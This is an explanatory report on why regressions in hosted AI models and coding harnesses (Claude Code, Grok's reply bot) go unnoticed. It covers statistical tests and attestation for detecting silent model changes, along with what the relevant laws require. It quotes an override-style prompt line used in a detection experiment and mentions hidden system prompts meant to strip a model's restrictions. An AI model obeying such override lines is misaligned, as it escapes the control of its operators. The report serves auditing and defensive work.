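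Real conversations would have shown engineers exactly what the service was sending, but Anthropic's privacy rules limit their access, particularly to conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback. According to the postmortem, as quoted by Willison (2025), this "created challenges in investigating reports". Most customers would probably want such a rule, so the company can't simply drop it to find bugs faster.

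Online complaints spiked on August 29, the day a load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic's engineers did not immediately connect the two because the change was routine and the company had no clear way to match complaints with recent infrastructure changes.

### Staff and customers on different builds

Many software companies have employees use their products before and after release, a practice known as dogfooding. In early 2026, many of Anthropic's employees were using a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features, not the one customers had. When complaints arrived in early March, the company could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and neither employees' use of the product nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problems.

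The caching bug, which deleted the model's earlier reasoning, was especially hard to catch. Anthropic says the change that introduced it passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of a program), end-to-end tests, automated verification and internal use by employees. To catch the bug, a tester had to resume an idle session, or one the program wrongly treated as idle, and continue for at least two turns.

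Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find. One changed how the server queued messages for staff only, so employees were using a slightly different service from customers. The other was the change to how Claude Code displays thinking, which hid the bug from Anthropic's engineers even when they tested the public build. They needed over a week to find and confirm the cause.

Anthropic later ran its AI code-review tool on the code changes that had introduced the bug. The tool found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code repositories, but missed it when it used Opus 4.6. The bug arose from the interaction between Claude Code's context handling, the API and the model's extended thinking, so a reviewer who sees only one of them has little chance of finding it. The result probably overstates the tool's usefulness, because Anthropic ran it on changes it already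 knew were faulty and didn't say how often it raises false alarms about harmless ones. Opus 4.7 also came out three weeks after the bug shipped.

Testing before release missed the 3% drop from the word limits because it covered too narrow a set of tasks, and only a broader set of evaluations showed the drop. Anthropic didn't say whether its weeks of testing covered Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which received the instruction although it was meant for Opus 4.7.

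### Changes that went around xAI's tests

The May 2025 failure is weak evidence about the quality of xAI's tests, because the edit bypassed the company's review. According to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, X users spotted the problem first, as they had with the similar edit in February.

The July failure is more informative, because xAI (2025) describes quite thorough testing. The company first evaluates the "raw intelligence and general hygiene" of each new version of the Grok model. Staff then connect the model to the reply bot and test the whole system, partly by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and try the bot's system prompt on a range of the personas found on X. Technical staff also monitor the live bot.

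Nearly all of this testing follows the arrival of a new model, but the July fault came in through a code update. xAI says it also tests changes to the bot before release, but it hasn't said whether it tested this one. If it didn't, it was testing new models when it also needed to test code updates. If it did, the tests may have used the intended prompt instead of the text the live code assembled. The test posts may also have been too polite to expose the fault, since the worst replies came in threads that were already hateful.

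### How large a test would need to be

Even a test on the right system can miss a real drop, because pass rates vary from run to run. The number of tasks needed for each version is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the pass rates of the old and new versions. The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5% when nothing has changed (a two-sided test), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a real drop, which statisticians call 80% power. The figures below are illustrative. They assume that the old version passes 60% of its tasks, that each task is an independent sample, and that a misrouted request fails 10 percentage points more often than a normal one. Anthropic published the shares of misrouted requests but not how much worse the answers were.

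| Situation | Drop in the average | Tasks needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| Every request gets 3 points worse | 3 points | about 4,200 |
| 16% of requests go to the wrong servers | 1.6 points | about 14,800 |
| 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers | 0.08 points | about 5.9 million |

If the 3% drop from the word limits was in percentage points, a benchmark of 500 tasks would have detected it about one time in six. Weeks of testing could therefore have missed it by chance, even if the original evaluations had included the right kind of task.

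Detecting a drop in score half as large takes four times as many tasks, so the routing bug barely showed in average scores. A large evaluation might have found it at its peak, when it affected 16% of requests, but that peak lasted only an hour. During most of August it affected around 0.8% of requests, too few for any realistic benchmark to detect.

Testing the suspect part separately is more useful. If engineers run the same test on the ordinary servers and the long-context servers, the scores differ by the full 10 points, and about 385 tasks per group are enough to detect the difference. A test of the mixed traffic needs about 15,000 times as many. But somebody first has to suspect the servers, or the company has to test every type of server routinely.

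Giving both versions the same tasks also reduces the number of tasks needed. Suppose 9% of the tasks are passed only by the old version, 6% are passed only by the new version, and both versions get the same result on the rest. The drop is still 3 points, but about 1,300 shared tasks are enough to detect it, instead of 4,200 separate ones.

Two other problems increase the number of tasks needed to detect a regression. Because the routing was sticky, an agent that makes 100 calls in one session may send them all to the same faulty server, so the session counts as roughly one sample, not 100. A company that runs 20 independent evaluations, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, also has a 64% chance of getting at least one false alarm. Lowering the rate to 0.25% for each evaluation brings this chance back to about 5%, but detecting a 3-point drop then takes about 8,000 tasks per version.

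### What the companies changed

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions of its serving software from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. It also promised better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening user privacy. Besides improving its tests, the company switched to an exact top-k, which removed the routine that had failed. It said it still needed steady reports from users because evaluations and monitoring were not enough.

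These changes suited faults in the numerical routines and the sampler. In 2026 the faults were in the context and settings that Claude Code sent, so evaluations of the servers had nothing wrong to find, though they may have helped Anthropic to rule the servers out quickly. The second set of promises therefore concerned the harness:

- More staff will use the exact public build of Claude Code.
- Every change to its system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model.
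- Engineers will keep removing lines one at a time to measure the effect of each.
- New tools make changes to the prompt easier to review, and new guidance tells staff to limit a model-specific instruction to the model it is for.
- Any change that might make the model less capable will get a soak period, in which it runs for a while before wider release, followed by a gradual rollout.

OpenAI had already moved its own employees onto the customers' setup during the 2025 Codex investigation, so that measure was not new. The soak period and the gradual rollout seem the most valuable. Even a few days of soaking would have included sessions resumed after an hour, which a quick automated test leaves out. With a gradual rollout, engineers can compare customers who have the change with customers who don't, in the same week and on the same servers. Live traffic easily supplies 14,800 sessions, but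 real work has no answer key, so engineers have to rely on indirect measures, such as how often users interrupt the model or undo its edits.

Testing prompts line by line can also produce false alarms. Testing fifty lines on three models takes 150 comparisons for each evaluation, so a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag seven or eight of them on average. Anthropic hasn't said how large its evaluations are or how it decides that a drop is real.

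The company also hasn't promised to announce every prompt change, which was a complaint on Hacker News. One commenter quoted by InfoQ found it deceptive to publish benchmarks and then change the system prompt used to obtain them. A published score applies to only one combination of weights, prompt and settings, and the company rarely says when it has stopped serving that combination.

After the May 2025 incident, xAI promised published prompts, tighter review and a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that its automated systems missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Less than two months later, the eleven lines reached the live bot without appearing in the published prompt. They came in through code, so a review of prompt edits would not necessarily have stopped them. The monitoring was apparently slow, since the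 bot ran with the lines for sixteen hours.

After July, xAI reorganised the software and added "observability systems and pre-release processes" that it did not describe. It also promised to publish the new system prompt, which helps outsiders only if the published file matches what the model receives. The direct remedy would be for xAI to record the complete text that the live code sends to the model and test the model with that text. xAI may already do this, as its statement does not rule it out.

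### When do laws and safety policies require another test?

A law or a company's own safety policy could also require re-testing. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the state's main law on advanced AI models, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations.

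The law doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to explain, in a published safety framework, how they decide whether a modification is large enough to need a new report. The text doesn't exclude changes to prompts or serving software, but its only examples of modifications are fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which both change the weights. Those examples appear in a passage on how to count a model's computing power. A developer could therefore reasonably conclude that rewriting a system prompt isn't a substantial modification.

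Even a report on such a change would probably not have exposed these failures. The law requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. This definition does not cover a model writing worse code. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

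The duty to report incidents has a similar limit. One kind of "critical safety incident" is an unauthorized modification of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. The May 2025 edit to Grok was unauthorized, but it changed the prompt, so this clause would not have covered it even if the law had already passed.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, asks them to consider the software around a model and the computing power available when it runs, because these can affect whether safety measures work. The report that a developer gives to the EU's AI Office must include the system prompt. The developer must update this report if it has reason to believe that a change has materially undermined its case that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The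 code's examples include access to additional tools, more computing power at inference, and new uses or integrations, none of which requires new weights. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change to customers. For its most capable models, it must also update the report every six months unless nothing relevant has changed.

Adding tools to a coding agent could therefore require a new assessment. Lowering Claude Code's default effort probably would not, because it reduced the computing power used for each answer, whereas the Code's example is an increase in computing power. A faulty top-k routine would require one only if it made the model materially riskier.

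OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's published framework under both regimes. For models subject to the EU's law, OpenAI says it will update its report if, for example, further training materially changes a model's capabilities, new uses or integrations materially increase the risk, or a serious incident occurs. The framework leaves out the Code's examples of extra tools and more computing power. Between full assessments, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think the risk has changed. The framework gives no criteria for deciding when a model has been "substantially modified", although the California law calls for them.

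The companies' voluntary policies are also meant to detect growing danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties its safeguards to capability thresholds at which a model could help cause severe harm. Anthropic introduced reports on the risks of all its deployed models in February 2026, and in May it revised its rules for updating those reports between scheduled dates (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic has also proposed that a US federal law require developers to update their published safety documents when models are "substantially modified". California's law uses the same phrase, and neither the law nor the proposal defines it.

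A model that forgets why it edited a file is no more dangerous under these policies, and perhaps slightly less. But a change that leaves the weights alone can make a model less safe, as the Grok instructions did. The EU Code covers this in principle, because a material change in a model's "propensities" (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) is among the grounds for a new assessment. However, developers must finish that assessment before release only if the change is deliberate. xAI did not intend to restore Grok's old instructions on July 7, so the Code would have required it to reassess the bot only after it learned what the update had done.

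## How can users, auditors and companies tell that something changed?

A rule that requires a new assessment after a change helps only if somebody notices the change. Users were the first to notice several of these failures, but a complaint is weak evidence, and a customer can get stronger evidence from a statistical test. The customer sends the same prompts before and after the suspected change, or to both the service and a trusted copy of the model, then compares the answers and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. Researchers have published a series of such tests since 2024, and the latest need only a few one-word answers per check.

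### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a cheap audit. For each prompt, the tester collects old answers and new ones, takes every pair of answers and counts the positions where both have the same token. If nothing has changed, an old answer should resemble a new one about as much as it resembles another old one. The distance between the two sets is

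$$d = m_{\text{old,old}} + m_{\text{new,new}} - 2\,m_{\text{old,new}}$$

where each $m$ is the average number of matches over one kind of pair. Statisticians call $d$ the maximum mean discrepancy. To judge whether it is large, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times, as Kröger and Barkett did, and recalculates it. The share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one is the p-value. If the p-value falls below the accepted rate of false alarms, usually 5%, the tester raises an alarm.

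Suppose the prompt is "The cat sat on the" and each answer is one token long. Last week four requests returned "mat", "mat", "mat" and "floor". Today four requests returned "floor", "mat", "floor" and "floor". Half of the pairs within each week match, and 6 of the 16 pairs that mix old and new answers match, so the distance is $d = 0.5 + 0.5 - 2 \times 0.375 = 0.25$. There are 70 ways to divide the eight answers into two groups of four, and 34 of them give a distance of at least 0.25. The p-value is therefore 49%, so these answers are little evidence of a switch from "mat" to "floor". If 30 of 40 old answers and 10 of 40 new ones had been "mat", chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries.

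Longer answers give more evidence of a change. In a test by Gao and colleagues, models continued 25 short Wikipedia passages for 50 tokens each, ten times per passage. The test caught Llama and Mistral models altered by quantization or watermarking with a median success rate of 77.4%. Watermarking hides a statistical pattern in the wording so that a host can recognise its own text. The test was much weaker at telling fp16 from fp32. It caught further training more than half the time after only 42 steps, even when the training examples were code and the test passages were not.

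In the summer of 2024 they applied the test to 31 endpoints (an endpoint is an address where a host serves one model) at nine companies that sold access to Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity failed every test, and on the Wikipedia passages its Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But a difference isn't necessarily a loss of quality. On a coding test, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The study disclosed this connection, and no host saw the results before publication.

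Gao's test is weakest when only some of the answers come from an altered model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from an 8-bit copy into those of the original. When 20% of the answers came from the copy, the test raised an alarm no more often than it would by chance. Anthropic's misrouting peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, so a test of this size could easily have missed it. Cai and colleagues also noted large distances between the answers of copies of the same model on different serving software. Simpler checks did worse. At temperature 0, none of the commercial hosts' answers to 100 prompts exactly matched a local copy's, and models asked about their own size or precision answered reliably less than 5% of the time.

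### Word counts and ranks

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, reduced each text to a single number, such as its word count or how positive it sounds. They then compared the two distributions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{old}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x) \right|$$

If 60% of the old reviews but only 45% of the new ones are shorter than 150 words, $D$ is at least 0.15.

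Detecting a small change from a model's output takes a great deal of text. Dima and colleagues had five older OpenAI models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then mixed two models' texts in different proportions. With 11,000 texts in each sample, word count alone was enough to detect a three-percentage-point difference in the mixture 97% of the time. With 22,000 texts, it detected a two-point difference 84% of the time but never a one-point difference. The newest model's 22,000 texts came to about 6.2 million tokens, which would cost roughly $75 at $12 per million. They compared models with different names and did not monitor a live service for unannounced changes.

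In one of their experiments, they kept the weights the same and changed only the system prompt. They had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews, then added the line "Ignore the following: You are the darkest and saddest LLM ever." Average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.58 to 0.42, and the test detected the change with near certainty. A line about being the "brightest and happiest" LLM also lowered the sentiment, to 0.48. The test would therefore have shown that something had changed, but the direction of the change would have been a poor guide to what the new line said.

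For open-weight models, a tester can compare the host's answers with those of a trusted local copy. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked the host each question once and the local copy 100 times. They scored each answer by how far down the local copy's list of likely tokens its words came, then ranked the host's score among the 100 local scores. If both run the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly, with about 10 of 100 questions in each tenth of the range. If 25 fall in the top tenth, the host is choosing unlikely words more often than the local copy does. The questions come from real chats and the host is sent each one only once, so a dishonest host would struggle to recognise the audit and answer it with the genuine model.

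Zhu and colleagues varied the share of altered answers from none to all and averaged the detection rate over that range. The average was 86% to 90% for hidden system prompts meant to remove a model's restrictions, 39% to 64% for 4-bit copies, and at most 13% for 8-bit copies. For two of the three models, the average for 8-bit copies was about 5%, the same as the false alarm rate.

They also compared their rank test with Gao's test on four live endpoints. In at least 94% of trials, both tests detected that Llama-3.2-3B at two hosts differed from the local copy. For Mistral-7B at Hugging Face, Gao's test raised an alarm every time and the rank test only 19% of the time. The host was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. When the researchers put the space back, Gao's test raised an alarm 21% of the time. Moving the same Llama model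 from one type of GPU to another raised alarms 9% of the time with the rank test and 14% with Gao's, compared with an intended rate of 5%.

Both tests check only whether the answers as a whole look right. The sampler check by Karvonen and colleagues can test individual tokens, but the tester needs the seed.

### Reading the probabilities instead of the words

Some services return log probabilities for the likeliest tokens along with the answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used these to build a far cheaper test. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token and record the log probabilities. For each token $i$ they average the values before and after, and the test statistic is the average gap:

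$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{\text{old}} - \bar a_i^{\text{new}}\right|$$

Shuffling again gives the p-value. The table returns to the eight invented requests about the cat, now with log probabilities.

| Request | Word returned | "mat" | "floor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | mat | −0.45 | −1.45 |
| Old 2 | mat | −0.47 | −1.42 |
| Old 3 | mat | −0.44 | −1.47 |
| Old 4 | floor | −0.46 | −1.44 |
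| **Old average** | | **−0.455** | **−1.445** |
| New 1 | floor | −0.50 | −1.35 |
| New 2 | mat | −0.52 | −1.33 |
| New 3 | floor | −0.49 | −1.36 |
| New 4 | floor | −0.51 | −1.32 |
| **New average** | | **−0.505** | **−1.340** |

$S = (0.050 + 0.105)/2 \approx 0.078$. Of the 70 ways to divide the requests, only the real one and the same split with the two groups swapped give a gap that large, so the p-value is 2 in 70, or 2.9%. Testing the words instead gave 49% for the same eight requests. The probability of "mat" fell only from about 63% to 60%, which a reader of the answers would not notice.

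To measure how small a change the test can catch, they built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered copies of a model by training it for another 1 to 512 steps, adding random noise to its weights, or deleting some of its weights. They applied it to five models of up to 8 billion weights and scored each test by how well it separated altered copies from the original, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log probability tracking scored 0.915, a set of 100 algebra questions 0.878, and Gao's test 0.670.

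The new test could detect a single step of further training. It was much worse at detecting LoRA training, which uses less compute because it adjusts only a small add-on to the weights. One LoRA step changed a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did.

The main obstacle is access. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. According to Cai and colleagues, Anthropic's API did not offer them in March 2025, so customers couldn't have used this test on Claude that summer. In September 2025, OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 output tokens for requests to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, which makes a one-token test more expensive.

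### Prompts where two words tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect changes without log probabilities. At temperature 0, most prompts always give the same first token, so a slight change in the scores has no visible effect. But if two tokens tie for the highest score, almost any change will affect which one the model outputs. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues proved that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change disappears for an ordinary prompt and grows without limit for a tied one. Exact ties should never happen in theory, but they do in practice because of rounding, as with "mat" and "floor" in bf16, and because batches vary.

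To find these "border inputs", the tester sends random one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that give more than one answer. The tester then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts and, at every later check, sends each prompt three times. If each prompt is an even tie between two words, its three answers will be identical by chance a quarter of the time, so a single prompt would raise far too many false alarms. All five prompts will each give three identical answers in only about one check in 1,000. If a change breaks the ties, they will do so at every check.

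The method scored 0.9 on TinyChange, while Gao's test, adapted to temperature 0, scored 0.88 at about 30 times the cost. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on about three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. They couldn't use the method on OpenAI's open-weight models at Amazon because Amazon hides the reasoning and therefore the first token.

### Watching a service for months

The costs below assume hourly sampling at the prices Chauvin and colleagues used for GPT-4.1. The figure for Gao's test covers one answer per prompt each hour, so collecting ten answers per prompt takes ten hours.

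| Test | Needs besides the answers | Answers in one sample | Cost per year | Findings on live services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching tokens (Gao) | A reference sample | 250, of 50 tokens | $146 | 11 of 31 endpoints differed from the published weights |
| Word counts and sentiment | Nothing | 11,000 to 22,000 texts | Not published | None |
| Ranks | The weights and a GPU | 100, of up to 30 tokens | Not published | 2 of 4 endpoints differed |
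| Log probabilities | Log probabilities | 10 single tokens | $0.14 | 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints in over four months |
| Border inputs | Prompts that tie | 15 single tokens | $2.20 | 8 changes across 53 endpoints in 23 days |

An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise about 438 false alarms a year. To limit these, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change in log probabilities only if the gap between two neighbouring days was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's usual level. The 37 changes they found are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but nobody has confirmed them. When the researchers asked four hosts about earlier cases, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, and the tracker found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

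One detection in the border-input study has been confirmed. The test had flagged a Together AI endpoint for a Mistral model, and the company's public changelog records that on January 29, 2026, it redirected requests for that model to an entirely different one.

Unlike most public trackers, Stability Arena has a documented method, which Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. Every few hours it sends an endpoint 800 short requests and compares the meaning of the answers with that of a baseline sample, using the same kind of vectors as Kröger and Barkett. It adds up the evidence over successive checks and raises an alarm only when the total passes a threshold. In trials with known changes, it caught a new model, a new version, 8-bit quantization and a different inference engine at the next check, but it took 18 checks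 to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In November 2025 it found Kimi K2 completely stable on Moonshot's own service, but almost every check of the same model on another host, DeepInfra, raised an alarm.

Trackers that run full benchmarks are harder to sustain. DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *AgentProv* (2026) adapts Gao's distance for agents by comparing which tool a model picks in a fixed set of situations, a choice that ordinary text tests don't cover.

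### An alarm doesn't name the cause

In the border-input study, Chauvin and colleagues define a change as a difference in the weights, but they list system prompts, compilers, GPUs and misrouted requests among the other things that can change a model's output. Because the weights and these other factors all affect the answers, a test of the answers alone can't show which one changed. In trials by Leshin and colleagues, moving the same weights from vLLM to Hugging Face's library raised the same kind of alarm as replacing Qwen with Llama. When their tracker flagged the host Parasail in December 2025, the company said a machine had failed and it had switched to another hardware provider.

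A tester can narrow the search by sampling more than one service.

| What changed | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| The product, but not the API behind it | The harness, the system prompt or the product's settings |
| One host of an open-weight model | That host's serving stack or its copy of the weights |
| Every host on the same day | A new file or template from the developer, or a bug in a shared engine |
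| Nothing, though users complain | A rare fault, or one that the test prompts don't trigger |

Tests of a model's API can miss faults in products that use the model, such as coding assistants. When Claude Code was losing the model's earlier reasoning in March 2026, hourly tests of the API would not have detected the problem because the API was unaffected. Tests of any other service that used Grok would likewise have missed the July 2025 instructions, which by xAI's account affected only the reply bot.

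Tests that read only the first token can also miss a change that only makes answers shorter, as Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge. A sampler that drops the right token, as Anthropic's did, can leave the log probabilities correct, so the more sensitive log-probability test might miss a fault that a reader would notice in the text.

### What companies disclose

Companies could make much of this detection work unnecessary by announcing their changes. In early 2026 an OpenAI employee, answering complaints on a public forum, wrote that the company doesn't change the weights or behaviour of its API models over time, except for bugs, small rounding differences and models whose names show that they will change, such as those ending in "latest". In ChatGPT and Codex, however, OpenAI may alter a tool, a system prompt or the default thinking time, or test a change on some users, and it doesn't log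 every small change. The employee also admitted that OpenAI had accidentally shortened one of ChatGPT's thinking settings the month before and restored it after people pointed this out. OpenAI had given the same assurance about the API in June 2023, and Willison (2023) noticed then that the assurance didn't mention ChatGPT.

| Disclosure | What it covers | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Dated model version | The weights | The serving stack can still change |
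| Published system prompt | Part of the context | xAI's eleven retired lines were not in the published file |
| Release notes | Announced changes to a product | Many people missed Claude Code's lower default effort |
| Status page | Faults the company has already found | Anthropic marked the Sonnet 4 problem resolved before all the corrected routing was in place |

OpenAI also returns a code called system_fingerprint, which is meant to identify the configuration behind an answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, recorded it 69,600 times over two months for six model names. None of the names, including the dated versions, referred to a stable configuration. The configuration can change while the weights stay the same, so this doesn't contradict the employee. But if the code changes constantly while behaviour stays much the same, a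 new code doesn't help users detect a regression. Ristea and Mavroudis are more concerned that safety evaluation results may no longer apply to the service people are using now.

### Proof from the hardware

Cai and colleagues propose a stronger remedy called attestation. Some recent chips have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that the machine's operator can't read or alter. The hardware can sign a record of the software and weights in that area, and a customer can compare the record with published checksums. Unlike a statistical test, this would reveal a substituted model even if its answers were almost identical to the original's.

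The cost in speed is modest. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3 8B on one NVIDIA H100 GPU with and without the protection:

| Measure | One request at a time | 64 at once |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wait for the first token | 9.2% | 16.2% |
| Loss of total speed | 15.4% | 2.9% |

A busy host would see figures close to those in the second column. *EnclaveX* (2026), which tested the newer H200, also found that the relative overhead shrinks as batches and prompts get larger, and that adding attestation to a machine already in protected mode adds no measurable overhead. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that protected CPUs can sometimes be cheaper for this work than protected H100s. Mathematical proofs that the calculation was done correctly would remove the need to trust the chip, but in one such system they took several minutes to generate for a model with 13 billion weights.

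Attestation faces larger obstacles than speed. Hosts need particular chips and software, and they have to be willing to offer it. Customers can interpret the signed record only if they know what it should contain, which according to Cai and colleagues requires open-source serving software and a way to distribute and verify checksums of the weights. That is feasible for a company hosting Llama but much harder for Anthropic or OpenAI, whose serving software is private and changes often, so the approved record would have to change with every update. Customers would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host.

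Attestation would cover a system prompt only if the signed record included the prompt. It also identifies the code without showing that the code is correct. A server running Anthropic's faulty top-k routine would have passed attestation, because that was the software Anthropic had installed.
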